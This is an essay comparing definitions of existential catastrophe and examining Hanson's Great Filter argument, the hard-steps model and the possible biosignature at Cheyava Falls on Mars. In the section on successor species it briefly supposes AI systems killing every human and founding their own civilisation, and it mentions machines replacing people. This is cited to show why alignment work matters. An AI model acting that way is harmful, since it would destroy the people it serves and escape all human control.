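Calling an extinction "premature" requires a standard of comparison. A society that stayed on Earth and died with it in a billion years would have lasted far longer than *Homo sapiens* has so far, but not nearly as long as a civilisation that had settled other stars. Bostrom takes "prematurely" to mean before technological maturity, so a definition that leaves maturity out needs a different standard.

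A slightly wider definition adds collapse without recovery. According to *Existential catastrophe*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, the collapse must be global. This definition covers a nuclear war whose survivors can never rebuild. It still leaves out the surveillance regime, because the regime's infrastructure may continue to work well.

### Humanity's long-term potential

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This includes extinction, which leaves humanity with no potential, but it can also cover disasters that people survive. In his account, humanity loses its potential by getting locked into a bad set of futures, which could be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation continues with little or no value.

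Greaves considers this essentially equivalent to Bostrom's general definition. Ord also uses "humanity" broadly. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes his explanation that the word does not exclude other animals, successors to *Homo sapiens* or creatures elsewhere in the cosmos. However, Ord's account has no counterpart to Bostrom's class of permanent stagnation.

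A definition in terms of lost potential is hard to apply when the loss might not be permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord change their example so that humanity has a slight chance of escaping the totalitarian regime. It would be strange to deny that the takeover was an existential catastrophe, since we would have almost the same reasons to prevent it as if escape were impossible. But if we call it one and people later escape, they never permanently lost their potential.

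### A large share of expected value

Their solution is to count any event as an existential catastrophe if it causes humanity to lose "a large fraction of expected value". Suppose a free future is worth 100, life under the regime is worth nothing, and humanity has an 80 per cent chance of a free future, so expected value is 80. If the regime takes over and leaves a 1 per cent chance of escape, expected value falls to 1. The takeover is therefore a catastrophe whether or not anyone escapes later.

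If the rulers then remove the last chance of escape, expected value falls from 1 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that this is a second existential catastrophe, although the first destroyed 79 times as much value. If people escape instead, expected value rises to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an "existential eucatastrophe", using J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. The origin of life was probably one, and so is getting past any great filter, since success was unlikely beforehand.

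They also note that Bostrom compares humanity's future with the most optimistic potential it could reach, so failing to achieve a eucatastrophe counts as a catastrophe. On their approach, humanity can lose only what it had some reasonable prospect of getting, so a civilisation that never discovers some extremely unlikely route to a wonderful future has lost very little expected value.

### Greaves's more exact version

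Greaves asks what it means for an event to "cause" such a loss. One could count the value that humanity actually loses. But if somebody helps a stranger across a road, the small delay may change which children people later conceive, and one of those children may become a permanent dictator. Helping the stranger would then count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves doesn't think this result rules out the definition, but it is strange enough to make a definition based on expected value attractive.

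Her test for an event C can be written

E(V) − E(V, C) > α[E(V) − E(V, X)]

Here E(V) is the expected value of the future as things stand, E(V, C) is its expected value if C happens, and X is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity. The number α is the minimum fraction of the value at stake that humanity must lose. Greaves suggests that either 50 or 90 per cent would be reasonable. The test assumes that extinction would be very bad. If extinction would make the world better, the right-hand side is negative, and an event that changed nothing would pass the test. Greaves recognises that people who hold this view need a different benchmark.

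"If C happens" is ambiguous too, because an event can lower expected value either by causing harm or by being evidence of it. Suppose a dictatorship has secretly made its rule permanent, and people go on hoping for a successful rebellion until somebody discovers the secret. Expected value falls sharply if we simply update on the discovery, but the catastrophe surely happened earlier. Greaves therefore uses "counterfactual imaging", which considers only what the event would bring about. Discovering the secret does not make the dictatorship any more permanent, so the discovery is not a catastrophe.

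In another of Greaves's examples, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all. The victims leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. The torture could reduce expected value as much as extinction would. Greaves thinks we might want to exclude this case because the cases people worry about involve lasting losses, so her preferred definition requires "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity".

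This seems to bring back the problem of the regime that people might escape. In a note, she suggests asking whether the future from every later date onwards has also lost a large fraction of its expected value. If we answer using the probabilities from before the takeover, the regime still qualifies even if people eventually escape. The torture does not qualify, because the centuries after 2200 are unaffected.

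### MacAskill's challenge to the two-way split

All these definitions separate catastrophes from everything else. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) doubts that this is the most useful division. Forethought's series *Better Futures*, which includes his essay, splits the problem into "Surviving", the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing", the expected value of the future if humanity survives. In his illustration, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and the future if it does is worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one, so the expected value is 8 per cent of the best. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 10 per cent, while doubling the value of the futures in which humanity survives would raise it to 16 per cent.

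Given these figures, the threshold for existential catastrophe matters a great deal. If 10 per cent is low enough to count as "dismal" in Bostrom's sense, MacAskill's typical surviving future may be an existential catastrophe, and much of the work he recommends would be existential risk reduction, even though he calls it something else.

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi take the argument further with an example in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. A strong world government could remove this risk, but it would reduce the value of civilisation by 5 per cent at all future times. If the future is worth 100 when civilisation survives without this government, expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Bostrom's maxipok rule favours the government even though it lowers expected value.

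The rule would be safe if almost every possible future were either close to worthless or extremely good, and nothing we did could produce one in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this claim "Dichotomy". They quote Bostrom's remark that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad.

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *How hard to achieve is eutopia* (2025), compare reaching a near-ideal future with sailing to an uninhabited island. A crew is more likely to succeed if the island is large or they navigate well. Similarly, Dichotomy could be true because very good futures are common or because societies reliably find their way to one.

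Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would eventually approach the best possible course. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is valuable but not care, or might refuse to listen to moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

If value had a fairly low upper limit, a happy society of modest size would already be near it, and good futures would be easy to reach. MacAskill and Assadi object that the badness of suffering does not seem to be limited in the same way. About 10²² star systems are within reach, and people with terrible aims could fill them all with suffering. If one solar system can hold nearly all the good there could ever be, even a tiny chance of suffering on that scale would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. An upper limit on value would then be a poor reason to concentrate on survival.

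Dichotomy might also hold if the best use of resources were thousands of times better than any other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi point out that valuable arrangements of matter can be likely even if almost all possible arrangements are worthless. Almost no possible arrangement is a working car, yet General Motors makes cars. They take no position on how much better the best use would be. Even if it were thousands of times better, different groups might control different parts of space, and the total value could be anywhere from almost nothing to the maximum, depending on how much territory belonged to groups that put it to the best use.

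Their world-government example depends heavily on the words "at all future times", since most political arrangements do not last. They answer that advanced AI systems could copy themselves exactly, compare themselves with backups and enforce a constitution indefinitely. Groups that settled other stars might also be able to defend those stars forever. Neither mechanism exists yet, so permanent losses of a few per cent are possible but far from established. The logical objection to Bostrom's rule still holds, because preventing a catastrophe can lose more value than it saves.

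Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) proposes aiming for a viatopia, "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". MacAskill compares it with a good education for a teenager who has not chosen a career. He contrasts this approach with utopianism, which aims at a fixed ideal, and with "protopianism", which solves urgent problems one at a time. One possible viatopia is the "long reflection" that he and Ord proposed earlier, in which people are safe and debate what a good life would be.

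MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, technological capability, coordination, a low risk of catastrophe and the freedom to change course. This is very close to the state Bostrom wants humanity to reach, but a viatopia needs only enough technology to stay on course, which may be far less than technological maturity.

### Six futures compared

The table applies each approach to six futures. The extinction-only definition and the version that adds irreversible collapse share a column because their verdicts are the same for all six. Viatopia is a target, not a definition of catastrophe, so the last column shows whether humanity would still be on track for a near-best future.

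| Future | Extinction or irreversible collapse | Bostrom's maturity classes | Lost potential | Lost expected value | On track for a near-best future? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flourishing society never develops advanced technology | No, until it dies out | Yes | Only if it lost the chance of something much better | Depends on how good larger futures would be | Probably not |
| The world permanently bans dangerous research | No | Only if the ban prevents maturity | Only if it closes off most good futures | Depends on the dangers and benefits it prevents | Depends on what it blocks |
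| Machines without consciousness replace people and reach maturity | Depends on whether "life" must be sentient | Yes | Yes, if value needs consciousness | Yes, on the same condition | No, on the same condition |
| A war kills 90 per cent of people and civilisation recovers | No | No | No | Perhaps, judged at the time | Depends on what survivors build |
| Humanity dies out soon after maturity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless its prospects were already poor | No |
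| Another intelligent species replaces humans | Depends on who counts as a successor | Depends on what the successors are like | Depends on what the successors are like | Depends on what the successors are like | Depends on what the successors are like |

**The flourishing society.** The verdicts differ mainly because of a value judgement. Suppose a decision fixes this society's path forever, guaranteeing 10¹⁶ lives, and that without it humanity would have had a 1 per cent chance of spreading through space and producing 10³² biological lives. The expected number of lives without the decision was at least 10³⁰, so a total utilitarian regards the guaranteed 10¹⁶ as a loss of nearly everything.

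Someone who thinks value has a ceiling may disagree. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "Common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live freely and happily with little suffering. They report an intuition that nobody should exchange it for a 0.1 per cent chance of something better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. Science still advances in their utopia, unlike in the flourishing society with modest technology, but a person with this intuition could easily feel the same way about both. On that view, guaranteeing the flourishing society might raise expected value, because it would remove the risk of extinction.

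The judgement also depends on what counts as an "event". Greaves finds it natural to call the first settlement on another planet an event, but not humanity's failure ever to build one. A society that simply never develops may therefore suffer no existential catastrophe, whereas a decision that made development impossible could be one.

**The research ban.** Judging the ban mostly requires knowing what it would do. A ban on engineering deadlier viruses might leave every other route to technological maturity open, while a ban on all research into machine intelligence might not. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving without a ban and 95 per cent with one, but the ban removes 30 per cent of the value of every surviving future. If a surviving future without the ban is worth 100, the ban lowers expected value from 80 to 66.5.

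That loss of about 17 per cent falls below both of Greaves's thresholds for an existential catastrophe, but MacAskill would still count it against the ban. If the ban removed only 10 per cent of the value, expected value would rise to 85.5 and he would have a reason to support it. Someone who cared only about extinction would support the ban in both cases. MacAskill and Assadi also suggest that major treaties should lapse unless governments renew them, which would keep some of the protection without making a mistaken ban permanent.

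**The unconscious machines.** For Bostrom, life is intelligent if it can develop language, science, technology and cumulative culture. The machines can do this, so humanity in his sense has survived, and he classes the outcome as a flawed realization. By Greaves's definition of extinction, humanity has died out because its successors are not sentient. Although they define extinction differently, both would normally regard the outcome as terrible.

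Under the wider definitions, calling the machines' takeover a catastrophe also requires judging that a civilisation without consciousness has little value and believing that the machines lack consciousness. If someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the machines are conscious and live as well as people would have, replacing people loses 70 per cent of expected value. That loss is large enough for Greaves's definition if the threshold is 50 per cent, but not if it is 90. She also allows that unconscious machines might create large numbers of other beings with good lives, in which case their takeover need not be a catastrophe.

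**The war with recovery.** The verdict depends on when we judge the war. Suppose that just after it, the survivors have a 40 per cent chance of rebuilding everything and otherwise face permanent poverty worth almost nothing. The war has then destroyed about 60 per cent of expected value, enough to count as an existential catastrophe at the lower threshold. If the survivors recover, expected value rises again, so the catastrophe is followed by a eucatastrophe. Bostrom and Ord can say that no existential catastrophe happened, because humanity kept its potential, but nobody could have known this at the time.

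The 7.2 billion deaths alone would not make the war an existential catastrophe under any of these definitions. MacAskill and Assadi would also consider whether the survivors rebuilt a worse society. They call an event a "grand challenge" if decisions about it can change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent, a standard that a war on this scale would almost certainly meet.

**Extinction soon after maturity.** The approaches come closest to agreeing on this case. A newly mature civilisation has barely begun to use the resources within its reach, so its extinction destroys nearly all of its possible future. If the civilisation had good prospects, Bostrom would class this as subsequent ruination, not human extinction. If it matured in a way that doomed it, he would class it as a flawed realization, and most of the expected value was lost before anyone died.

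A deliberate ending is harder to judge. In a note, Bostrom says that humanity should ideally acquire the means of "collective euthanasia" in case long and careful deliberation shows that a quick end would be better than continuing, which he considers unlikely. If a wise civilisation reached that conclusion correctly, its extinction would not reduce expected value. On an extinction-only definition, it might still be a catastrophe, depending on what "premature" means.

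If intelligent descendants of raccoons took over the Earth, humanity would have suffered an existential catastrophe on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's simplest definition, because the newcomers would not be "our descendants". Greaves would not count this as extinction if the newcomers were sentient as well as intelligent. Bostrom's definition of humanity also seems to include them, provided that they arose before people died out. If they evolved millions of years later, humanity would already have gone extinct, which Bostrom counts as a catastrophe whatever the newcomers are like.

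These differences are mostly verbal, and people who settle them still have to ask how well the newcomers live and what they care about. But MacAskill and Assadi show that the wording can matter in practice. If AI systems killed every human and built their own civilisation, human-originating civilisation would continue. Under a rule that protected only the survival of human-originating civilisation, nobody would therefore have a reason to work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

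### Whether "potential" brings maturity back

Greaves considers three meanings of "potential", one of which is the value of the best future that remains possible. She objects that almost nothing is strictly impossible, since even an extinct humanity could reappear through an extremely improbable quantum fluctuation. A dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown would also not reduce potential in this sense, because the best future would still be possible. This meaning brings technological maturity back into the definition almost completely, because the best possible future will normally be one in which people can do nearly everything and use their powers well.

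Potential might instead mean expected value, which Greaves thinks is the best interpretation. Technological maturity then matters only if a person believes that much of the expected value depends on it. Someone who takes Bostrom's largest population estimates seriously and counts all lives equally will place nearly all expected value in technologically advanced futures. For that person, permanent stagnation is a catastrophe even though the definition doesn't mention stagnation. Cremer and Kemp describe definitions based on expected value as more abstract than Bostrom's but very similar to it. They are right about this person, but someone who thinks the flourishing society already has most of the attainable value can use the same definition and conclude that permanent stagnation is not a catastrophe.

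The remaining interpretation defines humanity's potential as the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. Greaves rejects this because a permanent dictatorship is a catastrophe precisely when people don't act well. If everyone acted well, the dictator would resign. However, this interpretation fits one case better than the other interpretations do. A free society that declines to develop still has all its potential, since its members could change their minds. Defenders of this interpretation would need to explain why the dictator's ability to resign does not preserve humanity's potential in the same way.

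Defining existential catastrophe by expected value makes the source of a disagreement easier to find, because people have to state their probabilities and what they value. But two observers with different evidence can judge the same catastrophe differently, as can one observer at different times. If people have known since 2010 that a dictatorship is permanent, its takeover no longer lowers expected value in 2023, because nothing remains to lose. Greaves suggests judging the takeover by the evidence available before it happened. This is sensible, but much more complicated than checking whether humanity has gone extinct.

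MacAskill's approach does not need an exact boundary between catastrophe and success, and it can count a lasting loss of 5 per cent. But it is harder to tell whether a society is on track for a near-best future than whether it has died out, especially when nobody knows what a near-best future would be like.

Greaves also explains why someone might choose a more descriptive term than "value". Researchers can concentrate more easily on the cases they think matter most if they describe those cases instead of making a judgement about value. Their choice of description still depends on their own moral and factual beliefs, so other people may think it covers the wrong cases. Bostrom uses technological maturity in much this way.

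## The argument that the absence of aliens is a warning

In his 1998 essay, Hanson asked how far along the Great Filter humanity has come. He argued that biologists, astronomers, physicists and social scientists together give us reason to expect a universe full of visible civilisations, so at least one of these groups must be wrong. Whether the absence of aliens is a warning depends on which group that is.

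### From a dead sky to a filter

Hanson's argument has three premises:

1. Life fills every niche it can reach, so some descendants of a civilisation like ours would colonise space once they could.
2. Colonisation on a large scale would visibly change planets, stars or galaxies.
3. Nobody has found any such change.

If all three are true, no civilisation has started a large expansion close enough, and long enough ago, for us to see the results. The observable universe contains about 10²² stars, so Hanson estimates that the chance that any given star produces such an expansion is not much more than one in 10²².

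Hanson bases his premise that advanced life would spread through space on evolution and human history. Even if most creatures ignore an empty niche, a few willing colonists are enough to fill it, and their descendants inherit the willingness. Imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time, but its competitors in Europe carried on. Hanson argues that even people who spent their lives in virtual reality would want more matter and energy for their computers, and would be safer from local disasters if they spread out.

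Growth makes it harder still to stay at home. A population that grew by 0.1 per cent a year would multiply by more than 10⁴⁰⁰ in a million years, which no amount of clever engineering could fit into the observable universe. (Hanson gives the rate as 0.001 per cent, at which the population would grow only about 22,000-fold. He seems to have written the fraction 0.001 as a percentage.)

Even a little nuclear waste dropped into a star would visibly alter the spectrum of its light, and a civilisation that turned its asteroids into solar collectors would change the star's appearance much more. Aliens might leave some regions untouched as nature reserves, but they would have to keep out poachers across enormous distances. Our galaxy also looks much like its neighbours, so if it were a reserve, they would presumably have to be reserves too.

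The absence of aliens is also less of a warning if travel between stars is practically impossible, even for tiny machines. There would then be less of a filter to explain, and humanity could survive without ever getting far from the Sun.

Hanson lists nine stages on the way to a visible expansion, and says that the list is not complete:

1. A suitable star system, including organic chemicals
2. Something that reproduces, such as the molecule RNA
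3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Multicellular life
7. Animals with big brains that use tools
8. Humanity's present stage
9. An explosion of colonisation

Scientists have plausible accounts of how life could get from each stage to the next, such as how RNA might have started to reproduce and how cells might have joined together into animals. Hanson also explains why a technological species would probably spread through space. But if all these accounts were right, we should see signs of such species in the sky. We don't, so at least one step must be far less likely than it looks.

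Hanson concludes that the easier we think it was for intelligent life to evolve, the more pessimistic we should be about our future, because any improbability we remove from the past must be added to the future. The total improbability must also be large enough to explain why we see no aliens. If intelligent life arose only once in every galaxy, that would account for a factor of about 10¹¹ and leave another 10¹¹ unexplained.

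### Five locks and the hard-steps model

Hanson, building on work by the physicist Brandon Carter, shows that the timing of events in the fossil record is much less informative about which steps were hard than Carl Sagan thought. Sagan concluded that the origin of life must be highly probable ("as soon as conditions permit, up it pops!") because life appeared fairly soon after the Earth cooled.

Some steps succeed or fail once, such as a star system forming with the right kind of planet. Other steps work by trial and error, so failing today barely affects the chance of succeeding tomorrow. Hanson illustrates these with a person who has one hour to open five locks in order by trying combinations. The locks have from one to five dials, with ten numbers on each.

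| Lock | Expected time to open it | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 hours | 0.0096 hours |
| 2 dials | 0.1 hours | 0.075 hours |
| 3 dials | 1 hour | 0.20 hours |
| 4 dials | 10 hours | 0.24 hours |
| 5 dials | 100 hours | 0.24 hours |

The person opens all five locks within the hour in only about one attempt in 10,000. In those successful attempts, the 10-hour and 100-hour locks each take about 0.24 hours on average, which is also the average time left over at the end.

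This happens because a hard lock is about equally likely to open at any moment in the hour. Write f₁, f₂ and so on for the chance per hour of completing each hard step, and t₁, t₂ and so on for the times the steps take. The probability density for a particular set of times is

f₁e^(−f₁t₁) × f₂e^(−f₂t₂) × … ≈ f₁ × f₂ × …

The approximation works because each f multiplied by its t is tiny, which makes the exponentials almost equal to 1. The formula no longer depends on the times, so every way of dividing up the hour is about equally likely. Making a lock ten times harder therefore makes success ten times rarer but hardly changes how the hour is divided among the locks when an attempt succeeds.

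Because of an observation selection effect, we could only find ourselves on a planet where every step towards intelligent life succeeded. If there were nine hard steps in a window of six billion years, the first would be completed within half a billion years in about 54 per cent of successful cases, however improbable it was. With three hard steps, the figure is about 23 per cent. Life's early start is therefore at most weak evidence that starting was easy.

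Hanson divides the Earth's history into five periods between major changes, lasting roughly 0.5, 2.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 billion years. These lengths are uneven, but the model predicts a lot of random variation. He then adjusts for events that had to wait for the environment to change. For example, large complex cells became common in the fossil record when oxygen built up in the atmosphere, which could not happen until the iron in the oceans had rusted. The cells may have evolved earlier, in populations too small to leave fossils. After these adjustments, he estimates seven to nine hard steps, about 0.3 billion years apart.

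Under the model, the time left over should be about as long as a typical hard step, so the Earth should have about 0.3 billion habitable years left, a prediction astronomers can check. In a later post, *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson uses an estimate of 1.5 billion years. That fits about three hard steps better than nine, because three steps and the time left over would divide a total of six billion years into four equal parts. Nine steps are still possible, since at least 1.5 billion years would then be left over in about 7.5 per cent of successful cases.

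If hard steps are typically 1.5 billion years apart, there has probably not been one since multicellular life became visible in the fossil record half a billion years ago. The post concludes that a catastrophe that killed almost every animal might therefore undo none of the hard steps, and that evolution would have a long time to produce another intelligent species. Critics have challenged the hard-steps model, but if it is roughly right, human extinction alone might not end the Earth's chance of producing a visible civilisation.

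### Eleven steps of one in a hundred

To see whether evolution could account for the whole filter, Hanson takes nine hard biological steps and adds two that happen only once. One is getting the right planet around the right star. The other is surviving the near future without destroying ourselves or permanently banning colonisation. If each of the eleven steps cuts the number of successes by an average factor of 100, the total is

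100¹¹ = 10²²

The combined improbability of the steps matches the number of stars. No single step has to be nearly impossible, which makes the filter less mysterious than its total size suggests.

Hanson treats a factor of 100 for a trial-and-error step as an expected time of thirty billion years, since such a step has about a 1 per cent chance of happening in 0.3 billion years. This conversion is rough, because in the lock model nine such steps would all fit into three billion years about three times in 10¹⁵ attempts, whereas nine factors of 100 imply once in 10¹⁸. An expected time of about 70 billion years per step would give the right total. If there were only three hard biological steps, and therefore five steps altogether, the five would need to average a factor of about 25,000 each.

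The calculation shows the filter could be mostly behind us, and Hanson thinks it probably is. He puts most of it in the evolution of life and intelligence, because he thinks we understand those steps least. He admits this reasoning is risky, and warns against attributing miracles to whatever we don't understand. He has some support from biologists, several of whom had complained that astronomers made intelligent life sound too easy, and pointed out that tool use like ours has evolved only once.

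Bostrom suggests that a past step is a good candidate for the Great Filter if it happened only once and took a long time even after everything it needed was in place. Flight, sight and photosynthesis fail this test because each evolved several times. The origin of life may pass, since nobody has observed it and laboratory attempts had produced little more than a few amino acids when he wrote. Another strong candidate is the change from simple cells to eukaryotes, the more complex cells with a nucleus. It took about 1.8 billion years and, as far as anyone knows, happened once. Under the lock model, a long delay can help tell hard steps from easy ones, but it can't show which hard step was hardest.

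A filter that is mostly in the past can still leave us in serious danger. If the eleven steps are equally hard, humanity has only a 1 per cent chance of completing the last one, even though ten elevenths of the filter is behind us. Hanson's 2010 blog post *Beware Future Filters* made a similar point. If 10 per cent of the filter remains, measured on a logarithmic scale, our chance of ever starting a visible expansion is below 1 per cent. For even odds, nearly 99 per cent of a filter of 10²² would have to be in the past. Hanson still thought it most likely that almost all of the filter was in the past, "perhaps at the origin of life", but he was not willing to bet the future on that.

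### Why Bostrom hopes Mars is dead

Bostrom wrote in 2008 that he hoped spacecraft would find only dead rocks and sand on Mars, though most people would be delighted if they found life. If life had arisen independently on two planets of the same star, it could hardly be rare, and it must have arisen millions of times across the galaxy. The rarity of life's origin could then no longer explain why we see no aliens, so the filter would have to be at a later step, possibly one still ahead of us.

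The more complex the independently evolved life we discovered, the worse the news would be. If we found bacteria, the filter could still lie in the steps between simple cells and humans. Multicellular life would rule out many of those steps. A fossil of something like a vertebrate would rule out so many that Bostrom would expect most of the filter to be ahead of us. He thought this would be the worst news ever printed on a newspaper's front page, although most readers would be thrilled.

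Radio signals from another civilisation would be bad news for the same reason, because they would mean that evolution had reached roughly our level twice. Hanson adds that a closer source would be worse news, since close neighbours suggest that such civilisations are common. On this argument, the best result of a search for alien signals would be to find nothing.

A small example shows how the reasoning works. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose somebody believes that most of the filter is concentrated in one of four places, and gives them the probabilities in the column headed "Before". Suppose also that independent life on Mars would be practically impossible if the origin of life was the filter, and that otherwise there would be a 10 per cent chance of finding independent microbes there. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a late filter after such a find is

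(0.20 × 0.1) / (0.50 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.20 × 0.1) = 0.02 / 0.05 = 40 per cent

The example assumes that finding a vertebrate-like fossil would be practically impossible if the filter came anywhere before complex animals, and equally likely in the other two cases.

| Where most of the filter lies | Before | After finding independent microbes | After finding an independent vertebrate-like fossil |
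|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 50% | About 0 | About 0 |
| Between simple cells and complex animals | 25% | 50% | About 0 |
| Between complex animals and humans | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Ahead of us | 20% | 40% | 80% |

The microbes make a late filter more probable only by ruling out another explanation, whose probability is then divided among the remaining ones. They do not themselves contribute to any future disaster. Someone who had thought the origin of life was unlikely to be the filter would therefore learn little from them. If that explanation had started at 5 per cent instead of 50, and the others had kept their proportions, the probability of a late filter would rise only from 38 to 40 per cent.

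Finding Mars lifeless would be only slightly good news. With the numbers in the table, the probability of a late filter would fall only from 20 per cent to about 19, because a lifeless Mars was likely in every case. Bostrom's hope that Mars is lifeless is therefore mainly a hope to avoid the bad news of finding life there.

The example also assumes that most of the filter lies in one place. Suppose instead that Hanson's eleven steps were equally hard, each with a 1 per cent chance of success. If the origin of life then turned out to be easy, the other ten steps would need average odds of about 1 in 158 to produce the same total. Humanity's chance of passing the last step would fall from 1 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. That is bad news, but it is a small change for somebody who already expected a 99 per cent chance of failure.

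### The spots on a Martian rock

Bostrom's argument became less hypothetical in September 2025, when NASA's Perseverance team reported a possible sign of ancient life. *Redox-driven mineral and organic associations in Jezero Crater, Mars* (Hurowitz, Tice and colleagues, 2025) describes mudstones in an ancient river valley that once fed a lake. The rover found the most interesting features on a rock nicknamed Cheyava Falls. In July 2024 it drilled a core, called Sapphire Canyon, from the rock and sealed it in a tube.

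The mudstone contains organic carbon and two kinds of tiny markings. Dark nodules about 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres across, which the team nicknamed poppy seeds, contain an iron phosphate that is probably vivianite. Larger "leopard spots", up to a millimetre across, have dark rims of the same material and paler centres containing an iron sulphide, probably greigite. The markings aren't sorted into layers as drifting grains would be, so they probably formed by chemical reactions after the mud had settled.

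In these reactions, organic matter would have passed electrons to iron and sulphur. Iron that has gained electrons no longer gives rock its rusty colour, and the measurements fit this well. The patch with the strongest signal of organic carbon also had the most vivianite and greigite, and its mud was the least red. Across the valley, a patch with no detectable organic carbon was the reddest and had the least of these minerals.

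On Earth, microbes often drive such reactions because they get energy from them. Where there is no oxygen, they can use iron to "breathe", and then switch to sulphate, which gives them less energy. That sequence would explain the leopard spots well. The microbes would have used the available iron, started on the sulphate while some organic matter was left, and produced sulphide at the centre of each spot.

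But the same minerals can form without life. Hurowitz and colleagues assume a non-biological origin unless the evidence rules it out. Many organic compounds can transfer electrons to iron at between 10 and 80 °C, and these compounds could have come from meteorites or from chemistry on Mars. The rover can't determine whether the compounds in this mudstone could do this.

The sulphide is harder to explain without microbes. Organic matter can turn sulphate into sulphide by ordinary chemistry, but extremely slowly below about 150 to 200 °C. The mudstone shows no clear sign of such heating, and it would probably have needed burial under more than five kilometres of rock to get that hot. Volcanic gas could have supplied sulphide from elsewhere, but the rover had found no trace of a suitable source on its journey. Still, an unfamiliar planet could easily have chemistry that nobody has thought of.

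Hurowitz and colleagues therefore call the find a "potential biosignature", meaning a feature that could be biological but requires more data before researchers can decide. NASA's acting administrator was less restrained, saying it could be "the clearest sign of life we've ever found on Mars", according to WFTV's *NASA finds signs of ancient microbial life on Mars*.

Later work has not settled the matter. In 2026 researchers used one of the rover's instruments to examine the carbon in Cheyava Falls and a second rock about 100 metres away. They found large, complex networks of carbon atoms, which resemble both carbon left by living things on Earth and carbon from lifeless processes. Kyle Uckert, who helped lead the study, says in Geo News' *Nasa rover takes a closer look at organic carbon on Mars* (2026) that it does not "push the needle" towards either explanation.

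An earlier report of possible life on Mars gives reason for caution. When Hanson wrote his essay, scientists had just reported possible traces of life in a Martian meteorite from Antarctica, and he discussed what life on Mars would mean for the filter. Researchers later found that geological processes could explain some of those traces.

### Life with a shared origin

The meteorite also illustrates a problem with applying Bostrom's argument to Sapphire Canyon. Rocks travel between Mars and Earth, so microbes might have too. If life began on one planet and spread to the other, Martian microbes would be our distant relatives, and the origin of life could still have been a single lucky event. Hanson concluded that we would then know little more than before.

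If single-celled life drifted into the solar system from elsewhere, it might have had perhaps ten billion extra years to evolve. That would leave room for many more hard steps in the past, which is reassuring on its own. But the drifting cells would also have reached many other planets. Since none of those planets produced a visible civilisation, some later step would have to be correspondingly harder.

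Scientists would need to find that Martian life differed from life on Earth in some basic way to show that it arose independently. The markings on Cheyava Falls record a chemical reaction between mud and organic matter more than three billion years ago. Even if laboratory tests proved that microbes caused the reaction, the minerals might not show whether those microbes were related to us.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the markings have a 20 per cent chance of being biological, and that life on Mars has a 50 per cent chance of being independent if they are. Independent life then has a probability of 10 per cent. Treating every other case like a lifeless Mars, the probability of a late filter in the earlier example would be

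0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 19% ≈ 21%

This is barely above the original 20 per cent. The discovery is important for planetary science, but so far it is hardly a reason to be more afraid of the future. Even if a Martian microbe were confirmed and shown to have arisen independently of life on Earth, all of Bostrom's candidates for the Great Filter that come after the origin of life would remain possible.

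### Getting the sample home

The rover's scientists and press coverage of the mission agree that a firm answer will probably require laboratories on Earth. NASA and the European Space Agency had planned another mission to collect the rover's tubes, launch them from Mars and transfer them to a European spacecraft in orbit. According to Antena 3's *NASA crede că are deja o dovadă cu bioamprentă că a existat*, a Romanian summary of CNN's reporting, the estimated cost rose to about 11 billion dollars and the expected return slipped to 2040. NASA spent about 2.5 billion dollars before giving up the programme in its original form.

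NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, insists that the agency will fetch the samples, but says it is still undecided when, and whether robots or astronauts will do it. As of October 2026, NASA had no definite plan. *НАСА може би има доказателства, че някога е съществувал живот на друга*, Таралеж's Bulgarian account of the same CNN story, reports that Lockheed Martin has offered to return about 30 samples by 2037 for less than $3 billion, but NASA has not committed itself.

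China may bring Martian rock to Earth sooner. It plans to launch its Tianwen-3 mission in 2028, drill up to two metres below the surface, and return samples around 2031. The samples would come from the mission's own landing site, so they might show whether Mars had life without settling what made the spots on Cheyava Falls.

### What to do about a warning

Hanson thinks humanity should be more careful if much of the filter may lie ahead. In 1998 he suggested protecting ecosystems even if this substantially slowed economic growth, being especially wary of physics experiments that might destroy the world, and giving a much higher priority to projects like Biosphere 2, the sealed habitat in Arizona, that might help some people survive a disaster. He also wanted more research on every part of the filter. He wrote that knowing our prospects were bleak might at least help us improve them.

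By 2010 his advice was more specific. In *Beware Future Filters* he pleaded with people to stop broadcasting to aliens and called for more and better refuges, which he thought would protect against most of the dangers on his list. Refuges would do little against a world government that permanently stopped growth, so he also wanted extra effort to prevent such a government.

Carl Shulman's *Future filter fatalism* (2012) raises an objection with an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised but says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo that night, and Death finds him there the next day.

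Shulman argues that if a late filter has stopped nearly every civilisation, many of them probably saw the danger and tried to escape it. They too could have noticed an empty sky, worked out the argument and built refuges. Any strategy that humanity finds obvious probably occurred to them as well, and it did not save them. So our adopting a strategy is evidence that it fails, unless we have some reason to think we are very unusual in adopting it.

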